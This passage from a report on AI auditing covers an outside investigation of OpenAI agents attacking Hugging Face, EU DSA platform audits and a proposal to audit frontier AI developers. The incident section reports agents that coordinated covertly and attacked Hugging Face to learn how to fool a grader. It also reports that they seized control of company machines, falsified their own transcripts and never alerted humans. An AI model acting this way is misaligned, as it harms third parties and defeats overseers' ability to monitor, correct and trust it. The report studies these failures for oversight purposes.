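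OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. If it removed something important to the investigators' conclusions and the two sides couldn't agree on how to describe it, the investigators could tell readers about the removal.

The investigators could not query the main model. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI said that after the incident it "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research model, so that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators' access fell short of Cen and Alur's minimum for a meaningful audit. Unlike most auditors who have that minimum, though, they had transcripts from a real incident. Each transcript recorded one agent's commands, the results and the agent's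 written reasoning.

A transcript doesn't show what the agents would have done under different conditions. To learn whether they would have left Hugging Face alone if every task in the test had been solvable, for example, the investigators would have had to rerun the test with only solvable tasks, and they didn't have access to the model.

### What the agreement excluded

The two sides agreed that every other question was out of scope. The exclusions included:

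- earlier incidents in training, where agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May
- the agents' takeover of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after July 13
- whether agents on the same message board had attacked anyone besides Hugging Face
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how far the security breach extended
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and of its planned remedies

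The investigators' assignment also did not include checking OpenAI's public statements. OpenAI wrote its own report, based partly on their work, and the investigators did not see that report before publication.

In its post, METR had proposed three topics that the agreement left out: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and could correct it. Someone who wants to prevent the next incident would probably start with those three.

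The effect of the exclusions is clearest in the days before the attack. On July 4, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in the software store. OpenAI began a security investigation the next day and paused some tests. On July 6 it switched to a fresh copy of the store. It told the investigators that this erased the messages agents had been leaving for one another there. On July 7 it approved a restart. By the following evening, agents had set up new message boards in the same kind of store, and within four days hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face.

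An investigator free to choose what to examine would ask who approved the restart, what they knew about the earlier messages and whether anyone objected. None of the seven questions covers these points. The investigators could report that OpenAI restarted the tests, but could not assess whether it should have.

The cut-off date also weakened some of the evidence the investigation did cover. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20. By July 19, according to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator control of a group of machines that ran the store, which probably let them alter or delete old messages. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that this had materially changed their copy, because they had seen agents try and fail to delete messages and because the agents had little reason to do it. But they could not check, because they had no transcripts from those last days.

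### What the investigators found inside those limits

Working within their seven questions, the three investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts this with an earlier belief that only one or two agents had been responsible.

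According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI said in July that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. The transcripts pointed mainly to a different motive. Perhaps 30–40% of the test's tasks were impossible to solve in the required way, and many of the agents had been given such tasks. Within hours, these agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers anyway, but they didn't submit them because they expected an automatic grader to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how this grader worked so that they could fool it.

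OpenAI was not using such a grader. The agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

Probably no one could have established this without reading the agents' reasoning, and the finding affects the choice of remedy. A company that thinks its agents were after the answers will lock the answers away, which would have done little here because the agents already had them. Removing the impossible tasks might do more good. The finding also helps to answer OpenAI's added question about whether the test had contributed. That was a good question to ask, though a sceptic could suspect OpenAI of wanting to blame the test.

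The agents' reasoning also showed that they often recognised that the attack was outside their task. Of 533 agents already established on the message board when the attack took off, over 90% joined it. One declined after describing the activity as malicious. The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, but none of them did.

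The blogger TheZvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found that OpenAI's own 37-page report mostly confirmed what outsiders already knew, and that the investigators' 91-page report was far more revealing. OpenAI's report did cover the company's planned remedies, which the investigators could not cover.

### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

The investigators published a history of their drafts, which shows what they would have missed if OpenAI had limited them to the original two days.

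| Visit | Records they had | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 transcripts, later about 285. The full copy of the message board arrived late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so transcripts | A better account of the agents' reasoning and the kinds of message they sent, but great uncertainty about how well they had coordinated |
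| August 15–16 | About 1,300 transcripts | A chronology of the agents' joint projects, and the discovery that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 files by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This is a sensible way to find the most relevant files quickly, but it gives a poor picture of everything else the agents were doing. On August 3 the investigators told OpenAI that it could provide a broader set, or they could publish sooner with a clear warning about what might be missing. OpenAI chose the earlier publication, saying that collecting the rest would take substantial time.

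During the second visit, the investigators checked how complete their transcripts were. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the author of only three of those. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six. Because fifteen is a small sample, OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the team back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it used a much simpler rule, selecting every transcript from the test and the relevant dates that mentioned the main board's location.

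The investigators ran their check again on the larger set. They found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and the probable author of six more.

Other auditors could copy this method. An auditor who receives a selection of files usually can't tell what is missing. Here the auditors could check the selection against the message board, which was a separate list of events, and a hundred entries were enough to reveal a serious gap. The check depended on OpenAI handing over the whole board, which it had not done at the start of the first visit.

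The larger set changed the findings. On the third visit, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. They had thought it was the name of a stage in one of the agents' projects. They also discovered that at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained falsified entries. An agent would appear to run one command while a different one ran, or the transcript would show a result that the command hadn't produced. All the examples they found were small, obvious trials. But the transcripts were the investigation's main evidence, and before the third visit nobody on the team had known that agents could tamper with them.

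The extra transcripts were only part of the reason for that discovery. The investigators also had two more days, and they added a search specifically for tampering after following up odd results from an earlier search for deception. They might have found some of the 96 by running the new search on the old transcripts. The scope stayed the same throughout, with the same seven questions and the same dates, and the improvement came from more complete evidence and more time.

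### AI models as analysts

There were about 1,300 transcripts, and most were very long, often many millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). One person would need about 250 hours to read five million tokens, which is nearly four million words. So the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI raised the investigators' usage limit for the model from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

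The AI analysts made mistakes that people probably would not have made. One left out a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analyst review the case, it suggested that the first analyst might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

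A worse possibility was that GPT-5.6 Sol would lie to the investigators. They were relying on copies of it, and it had taken part in the attack as the model behind about 5% of the agents. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

These weaknesses don't affect all the findings equally. The investigators could check some of the analysts' work against known facts. For example, the analysts had estimated when each action happened, and their estimates were within a few minutes of the true times that OpenAI supplied for 20 actions. The findings that something rarely or never happened are much less secure. Wijk and colleagues report that agents seldom tried to deceive humans, as opposed to automatic checks, but that finding rests on searches by a model that sometimes failed to recognise deception in the text it was given. Definitions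 also made a large difference. A strict search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier, looser searches had put the figure at around 50%.

The team was limited more by its own time than by computing power. It ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts but didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of them. One of those three concerned evasion of security checks, so the report uses examples from the smaller set for that topic. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages in total, and another $400,000 of free computing would have given the same three people more pages to skim.

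Wijk and colleagues say the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI, and that they are less sure of their conclusions than they would be about a simpler incident that people could examine by hand. Both statements seem right. Using another company's model would have avoided having the model under investigation examine its own conduct, but it would not have solved the other problems. Readers asked whether OpenAI would have allowed that.

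### Whether the excluded parts mattered more

One commenter on the report's page on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, was glad that OpenAI had allowed the investigation but objected that the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. The commenter asked why nobody outside OpenAI was investigating the period when the agents gained administrator control of the company's own machines.

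There is a strong case that this was the more serious part. Hugging Face was able to shut the agents out of its systems on July 13, but agents that control the developer's own infrastructure might be able to interfere with the tools it uses to monitor them and switch them off. The earlier incidents in training may matter even more. If agents had been sharing messages without permission since May, the July attack was a late sign of a problem that began elsewhere in the company.

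The short time available is an argument for the narrow scope, but OpenAI could have allowed more. Three people had barely enough time for the questions they did have. If they had spread the same six days over the training incidents, the takeover and the remedies as well, they might never have measured the gap in their transcripts or found the falsified ones. OpenAI's staff were also still investigating the incident themselves. But OpenAI tripled the time when there was a good reason to, and it could have invited a second team or let the same one continue into September. In its July post, METR had envisaged investigations that lasted weeks or months, with complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved.

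Another commenter said the report wasn't independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite the team next time. They wanted investigators to have access and editorial freedom like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that this might require legislation. Others pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return twice when its first data was insufficient, and that the result was much better than only the company's own report.

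The investigators thought it very valuable to bring in outsiders at an early stage. In a summary with the same title as the report, Greenblatt (2026) called OpenAI's provision of staff and data an "excellent precedent". In a footnote, the investigators admitted knowing that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They said this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

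Refusing payment therefore solved only part of the problem, because METR still worried about losing access, which it needs as much as a paid auditor needs clients. METR's admission of this worry helps readers judge the report, but they can't tell from it which sentences would have been blunter. In addition to its redactions, OpenAI had commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

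The redactions appear to have done limited damage. The investigators had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their private report to OpenAI. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures, such as how many agents it had launched and how much computing power each could use, and some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators said that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions that the report points out. Redaction rights can do much more damage. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in assessing how far AI was speeding up the company's research.

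METR had obtained broader terms a few months earlier for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, which assessed the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to each company's most capable internal models, which the team could test for itself, and to non-public information such as how the companies used them. The assessment covered February and March, and one METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic. METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), adds that the agreements provided for a private report to each company. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* records that the companies then had a right of approval over non-public evidence. METR says its conclusion needed fewer caveats than its earlier work because of the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access. It also thinks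 it could repeat such assessments periodically. Regular assessments would have an advantage over an investigation like the one at OpenAI, because the company would have to agree to the dates before it knew what its agents would do.

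## European law that sets a wide scope

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires auditors to check far more than New York City's hiring law does, and most of the companies it covers have already had two rounds of audits. The DSA regulates online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its heaviest duties fall on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which the law calls very large online platforms and very large online search engines.

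Under Article 37 of the DSA, an independent auditor must check each of these services every year. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) explains that the audit covers every duty in Chapter III, plus any promises the company has made under the DSA's voluntary codes of conduct. The duties range from answering users' complaints to assessing threats to public debate. A platform can't negotiate an inconvenient obligation out of the audit, because its contract with the auditor must name all the audited obligations, and the auditor must attach the contract to the report.

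### How a law about platforms reaches AI

Large platforms use AI for much of what the DSA regulates. Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos each user sees, are the main example. A platform must explain the main parameters of its recommender system and offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling the user. It may not use sensitive data, such as a person's health or sexual orientation, to target advertisements. Articles 34 and 35 also require a platform to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" its service creates, including risks to fundamental rights, elections and minors.

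The law now also covers the chatbot ChatGPT. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced on August 31, 2026 that ChatGPT counts as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. A service's first audit period starts four months after its designation, and the auditor then has a year to finish, so the first report on ChatGPT should be complete by about January 2028.

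That audit may not cover everything people do with ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the duties apply to its search function, and that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use it for search are only some of its users. A question about a rash may or may not trigger a web search, and it isn't obvious that the difference should matter to an auditor.

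### What the auditor has to do

The platform chooses its auditor. It also pays for the work, as Google (2025) notes in its response to its own audits. The law bars auditors with conflicts of interest and limits how long one firm may audit the same platform. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (European Commission, 2024), which sets the detailed rules, also forbids the platform from influencing the auditor's methods, tests or conclusions.

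Under these rules, the auditor may see all the data it needs, including personal data, and may use the platform's computer systems and test environments, question its staff and enter its premises. These rights are far stronger than those of the investigators of OpenAI's agents. The auditor first estimates where the platform is most likely to break the law and where its own checks are most likely to miss something. It then examines the platform's internal controls and analyses other evidence of compliance. It must test the algorithms only if it has reasonable doubts about what the platform has told it, or considers such tests necessary.

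The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each obligation with "reasonable" assurance, which the regulation defines as high but not absolute. Each conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so the overall opinion doesn't show how many obligations the platform failed.

An auditor can't decide whether a platform acted "without undue delay" until someone sets a maximum delay. The European Commission's rules require the platform to hand over the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor bases its criteria on those. If the platform meets a benchmark that the auditor considers poor, the conclusion is positive with comments. For example, if a platform allows itself three weeks to answer a complaint and always meets that limit, the auditor may remark that this is slow, but on a plain reading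 of the rules it must still find the platform compliant.

Deloitte, which performs some of the audits, told clients that when the Commission consulted on a draft, many audit providers and platforms recommended basing the audit criteria on management's benchmarks. According to Deloitte, the final text removed any suggestion that auditors could substitute their own criteria.

### Results of the first two rounds

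KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two rounds:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative reports out of 19 in the first round. KPMG's figure of 84% implies 16, perhaps because KPMG counts reports without an overall opinion separately. In the second round, 19 services received a negative opinion. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive one. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because the Commission was investigating them on so many points. Temu and XNXX had not published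 a report by December 2025, as Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* also records.

The figures for single obligations are more informative, but they have limitations. The three percentages for each year add up to 100, so they leave out every obligation on which the auditor reached no conclusion. KPMG also audits some of these platforms, which gives it a reason to present the system as working. Some of the change between years may also come from how auditors write their reports. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions in 2024 to the highest share of negative conclusions of any service in 2025, but its 2025 auditor gave one conclusion per article of the law, and KPMG applied that conclusion to every obligation in that article.

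Still, auditors working through the long list found failures that few companies would have volunteered for inspection. When someone reports illegal content, Article 16(5) requires the platform to tell that person promptly what it decided and how to challenge the decision. In 2025, 43% of the conclusions on this duty were negative, up from 15% a year earlier. Auditors also found platforms that had no procedure for giving the legally required priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", which are expert organisations. A developer asked to name the essential properties of its service would probably not have thought of either duty.

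For recommender systems, by contrast, the share of negative conclusions on the duties to explain these systems and give users a choice fell from between 13% and 25% in 2024 to zero in 2025. Many of the previously negative conclusions became positive with comments, often because the platform still gave too little detail about how it weighted different signals. The counts don't show whether the platforms improved or the auditors became easier to satisfy.

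The third round is now coming out. Some companies had yet to publish when Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed it on December 1, 2026, in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. Generative AI appears throughout the new risk assessments. Google, for example, added the risks that people will turn to AI when thinking about suicide and form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. The Commission is investigating X over sexual images that its Grok chatbot allegedly made of people without their consent, but X mostly treated such images as a risk from AI tools elsewhere.

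Under the rules, the contract should describe how the parties allocate resources, but it doesn't have to state a fee or a number of hours. This makes the cost of an audit hard to establish, and a reader can't work out how much time the auditor spent on each item on the list.

### A clear duty and a vague one at YouTube

In the first round of audits, EY checked YouTube's compliance with Article 27(3), one of the clearer duties. It requires a platform that offers several versions of its recommender system to let users switch between them at any time. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) compared how auditors tested this and other duties on four platforms in *Beyond the Checkbox*. EY compared the output of YouTube's system before and after changing the options, determined that the user's choice influenced the main parameters, and reached a positive conclusion.

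This was a test of a real system, but EY did not report how large the influence was. If switching off personalisation changed one recommended video in twenty, the user's choice would have influenced the recommendations, but probably not in the way the user wanted.

The vague duty was Article 34, on systemic risks. For this duty, the auditor has to judge whether YouTube diligently identified, analysed and assessed the risks from its service. According to the audit report, as quoted in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025), EY inspected the scoring criteria and thresholds YouTube used to rate the probability and severity of each risk, along with YouTube's reasons for them. EY also read documentation and code for the recommender system and checked that the main parameters matched those YouTube had published. Holznagel could not tell from the report whether EY had questioned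 the scoring criteria or formed its own view of the risks.

EY's conclusions on YouTube's risk duties were favourable, but EY also stated that it gave no opinion or assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG made a similar statement in its report on TikTok, as did Deloitte in its report on LinkedIn. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) reviewed all 19 reports from that round and found that only X had received a negative conclusion on the risk duties, and that the auditors of four other platforms had declined to reach a conclusion.

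Suppose YouTube had given a low rating to the risk that its recommendations lead a depressed teenager to videos about self-harm. An auditor who worked as EY describes could confirm that YouTube had rated the risk, written down its reasons and applied the right threshold, without finding out what depressed teenagers see.

Audit results across all the services in 2025 show the same gap between clear and vague duties. On the duty to keep the documents behind a risk assessment, 87% of conclusions were positive. On the duty to identify and assess the risks, 32% were positive and 45% were positive with comments. On the duty to reduce the risks, the figures were 30% and 43%. For each of these last two duties, auditors reached no conclusion in about one case in six.

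### Facebook's definitions

EY's first report on Facebook is the clearest example of an audit using the platform's own benchmarks. EY copied the text of the law as its criteria and added "Management's definition" where Meta had one. EY and Meta had agreed in their contract that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation, and EY's report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Holznagel found no place where EY called one of Meta's definitions insufficient.

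| What the law requires | Meta's definition |
|---|---|
| Handle users' complaints in a "timely" way | Within 72 hours |
| Suspend people who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content | After seven violations in a year, a block of 24 hours |
| Show no advertisements based on profiling to users whom the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors | The age the user has stated |

Some of these definitions are reasonable. Seventy-two hours seems quick for a complaint, and Meta had stopped showing any advertisements to users it identified as minors, which is more than the law requires. But EY reached a positive conclusion even though the third definition counts a twelve-year-old who claims to be 21 as an adult, and most people who worry about children on Facebook are worried about children like that.

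An auditor that borrows a definition can also miss a fault it isn't looking for. The law entitles Facebook's users to the option of recommendations that don't rely on profiling. Campaign groups had complained that users had to keep reselecting this option. EY's report didn't mention the problem. EY hadn't asked what the law requires of the option beyond its existence.

The DSA set a wide list of audit topics, but on many of them the platform decided what counted as passing. Illinois's audits of AI developers will work similarly, although the DSA's list is longer and its auditors have stronger access rights.

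Solarova and colleagues also found that KPMG, auditing TikTok, admitted it couldn't establish whether users' choices had properly altered the recommendations throughout the year, because it lacked evidence on all the changes TikTok had made to the system. KPMG gave TikTok a negative conclusion. The other platforms' systems also changed constantly, but their auditors didn't raise the problem and gave positive conclusions. A reader who compared the reports would think TikTok had the worst controls, but its auditor may only have been more candid than the others.

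One proposal is for auditors to create simulated users, have them behave like real ones, and record what the algorithm shows them. This can reveal errors in a platform's own explanations. Earlier researchers who studied the reasons TikTok gives users for its recommendations found "You commented on similar videos" on 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on the platform's account of its algorithm would have had no reason to suspect this.

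### The auditors' defence

The auditors have a stronger legal case than their critics tend to admit. The European Commission's regulation directs them to base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks and to reach a mild conclusion if they disagree with one. They also had no settled standard for how much a video platform must do to protect public debate, and an accounting firm that invented one could expect an argument with its client and perhaps a lawsuit. Zornetta adds that financial auditors can rely on methods developed over decades, while platforms don't report their figures in the same format.

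Holznagel replies that Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance with the law, and they can't do that without deciding what the law means. On this view, the platform's benchmarks supply compatible measurements but don't settle the interpretation. Auditors would then interpret the law differently from one another, as lower courts do, which Holznagel considers useful while the meaning of the duties is still unsettled.

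The auditors' reading fits the regulation's text more naturally for duties such as answering promptly, but not for systemic risks. For those risks, the regulation has auditors analyse whether the company identified them "appropriately" and whether its safeguards are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". Auditors probably can't answer those questions by checking that the paperwork exists.

Public benchmarks have started to remove part of the problem. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and most companies now compare their practices with them, according to Scott and Jahangir. An auditor can use such guidelines to challenge a weak definition without inventing a stronger one. Pornhub has refused to verify the age of every visitor, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected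 that argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

### Auditors who decline to conclude

The audits have the widest gaps where regulators had the most concerns. In the first round, EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including the main duties on systemic risk and the safety of minors. It explained that the Commission was investigating Meta on these points and might have significant contrary evidence that EY hadn't seen. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO, advises auditors to withhold a conclusion in many such cases. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

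The regulation lets an auditor explain why it couldn't reach reasonable assurance, so the practice has some basis. But EY reported that Meta had cooperated fully and imposed no limits on its work, and in every audit someone else might know more than the auditor. Holznagel argues that an investigation should count as a reason for doubt, which under the regulation would call for more testing.

FTI Consulting reached negative conclusions on X's assessment and reduction of systemic risks, even though the Commission had been investigating X since December 2023. X had told FTI that a separate assessment of its data-related risks existed, but never produced it. X also treated its policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people purely as a safeguard, and FTI thought X should have considered whether the policy created risks as well.

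X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. It cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round it hired BDO, which reached no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating. According to KPMG, BDO's conclusions on individual obligations were all positive or positive with comments, but its overall opinion was negative because of the number of investigations.

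X's change of auditor proves nothing about its motives, because the law doesn't require a platform to keep its auditor and other EU rules make companies rotate theirs. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. But other auditors can see that X replaced FTI. Although the law set a wide scope for the audit, X could still choose who would interpret it.

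A negative opinion does not automatically lead to a fine. The Commission decides on penalties after its own investigation, and may use the audit as one source of evidence. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency duties, and it has since fined AliExpress €550 million in connection with illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

### External evaluators for AI models

A DSA audit of ChatGPT will examine an online service, but the model that runs it comes under another EU law, the AI Act. That law requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and reduce their systemic risks. Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on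 safety and security, and Meta refused.

The code names four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. This list is wider than the White House accord's but much narrower than the DSA's, and signatories have no equivalent duty to answer complaints.

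For each systemic risk, the provider must have both its own staff and qualified independent outsiders evaluate the model. It may do without the outsiders if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the process, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. In that second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

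Both exceptions make practical sense. A slightly smaller version of an evaluated model probably doesn't need a new team of virologists, and few virologists can test a language model. But the provider makes the comparison with the earlier model, so the results of its own tests can determine whether outsiders check them. The provider also writes the criteria for acceptable risk. If an external evaluator found that a model gives a novice substantial help with a pathogen, the provider would still decide whether that risk was acceptable, much as Meta decided what "timely" meant.

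The Commission's AI Office is better placed than ordinary readers of DSA audit reports to challenge such a decision. Signatories must send it a report on each model, along with any available reports from external evaluators or, if no external evaluators were involved, a justification under one of the exceptions. The AI Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

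Outsiders will find it harder to check evaluators under the code than auditors under the DSA. Holznagel, Albert and Solarova's team could criticise the platform audits in detail because the DSA made every platform publish a report. The code asks providers to publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

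## A proposal to audit the whole company

European auditors of online platforms must check a long list of duties, but the platforms define many of the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper from January 2026, proposes that auditors of frontier AI developers also check a long list, but decide for themselves how to measure each item. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, wrote it with 47 co-authors, who don't necessarily endorse every claim.

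Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that Brundage had just founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit to advocate such audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as an action-oriented think tank that plans some pilot audits but doesn't aim to become an auditor.

### Four kinds of risk

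The audits would cover harms that follow directly from something a company did or failed to do, in at least four categories:

- intentional misuse, such as a criminal's use of a model for a cyberattack
- unintended system behaviour, such as an AI agent that permanently deletes important files
- information security, such as the theft of a model's weights or of customers' data
- emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, or a chatbot that makes self-harm easier

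In each category, the auditor would verify the company's claims and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practices. Brundage and colleagues want both because some claims are trivial. If a company says only "we thought about safety before deploying this system", readers learn almost nothing when an auditor confirms it. Birch, the invented developer with five vague promises, would benefit much less from being vague under this scheme, since the auditor could compare it with more careful companies.

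Brundage and colleagues found that California's and New York's laws omit the fourth category, emergent social phenomena, while companies' own policies and the EU code of practice partly include it. Under this proposal, an auditor would have to look for problems such as the hypothetical Illinois chatbot that encouraged suicidal users, which the audit Illinois requires could ignore.

Brundage and colleagues tested their categories on the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public log of harm involving AI. The categories covered every incident except those that didn't involve a frontier system, such as incidents with Waymo's self-driving cars, and those that didn't cause very significant harm, such as a machine-learning book with made-up citations.

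This is an easy test to pass. "Unintended system behaviour" alone could cover most malfunctions, and the paper doesn't report how many incidents fell under the two exceptions. If 200 did, only 100 tested the list. The database also contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so it provides little evidence about harms that stay inside companies.

The scope still excludes what the proposal calls structural risks, which come from the way AI changes society as a whole. Its examples are people gradually losing skills because they rely on AI for analysis, broad economic change, and power cuts that do more damage because so much depends on AI. Brundage and colleagues don't object to auditing companies on these risks, but they didn't design their scheme for it. The boundary could be hard to apply. If schoolchildren stop learning to write because they use one company's chatbot for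 homework, an auditor could treat this as dependence on an identifiable product, which is in scope, or as a general loss of skills, which isn't.

### Models, hardware and governance

A lead auditor would examine the company through three "lenses". The first, models and systems, covers the public product, unreleased models and internal tools, along with the filters and security measures around them. The second, computing hardware, covers how much the company has, how well it is protected and what it is used for. The third, governance, includes how the company decides on releases, how it responds to incidents and whether its staff tend to cut corners.

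A safety auditor can count a developer's hardware to check for undisclosed models. Suppose a developer has 100,000 AI chips, and its records account for 90% of their time over 90 days. The unexplained tenth equals 10,000 chips running for the whole period. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, that is about 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the training computation that Illinois uses to define a frontier model. The chips may have been idle or running failed jobs during that time, but they could also have been training a model that nobody mentioned to the auditor.

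Auditors who examine a company's governance can better judge how far to trust everything else it provides. A safety report is more credible if its author could have delivered bad news without damaging their career. Brundage and colleagues take this lesson partly from engineering, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency, which blamed the 1986 Chernobyl disaster on both the reactor's design and "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules". An inspector who looked only at the reactor would have missed those errors and violations.

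### How a sound finding can mislead

The main argument for such a wide scope is that readers can draw the wrong conclusion about the company even when the auditor is right about the part they examined. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

An auditor may see only a developer's best-behaved system. Developers run many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model, so an audit of OpenAI's public models in June could have been accurate and still missed that model.

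Earlier versions of a model can also behave differently from the finished one. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Apollo Research tested intermediate versions from an OpenAI training run, after some additional training of its own. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version sided with the automatic grader against the developer's preferences 40% of the time, and a later one did so 87% of the time. Apollo expects some bad tendencies to appear partway through training and no longer be visible in the final version, which outsiders normally test.

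Changes after the audit can make its findings obsolete. The company might relax a filter, give the model a new tool or send some users' questions to a different model. Suppose it makes two such changes a month, and each has a 5% chance of seriously weakening a safeguard. After six months, the chance that none of the twelve changes has done so is 0.95^12, or 54%. Someone reading the report then has a 46% chance of relying on a conclusion that no longer holds.

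Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A criminal can split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and send them from several accounts. Researchers demonstrated this method before investigators found people using it. An auditor who tests one conversation at a time could find every answer acceptable. Testing parts separately can also make the risk look greater than it is, because a model with worrying tendencies may do little harm inside a system with strong controls.

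A company may also protect its public product well but its own secrets badly. It could check users' identities, limit how many questions they ask and watch for abuse, while leaving the model's weights on a poorly protected server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of those protections. At least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

These are good reasons to doubt a general conclusion from a partial audit. Brundage and colleagues say the errors are more than rare edge cases, but don't measure how often they happen. A narrow audit is also not in error if its conclusion is equally narrow. "We tested this filter in March and it blocked 97% of our requests" remains true whatever the company does with its servers. But customers and legislators usually want to know whether the company is managing its risks, and they can't learn that from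 accurate statements about filters.

### Four levels of assurance

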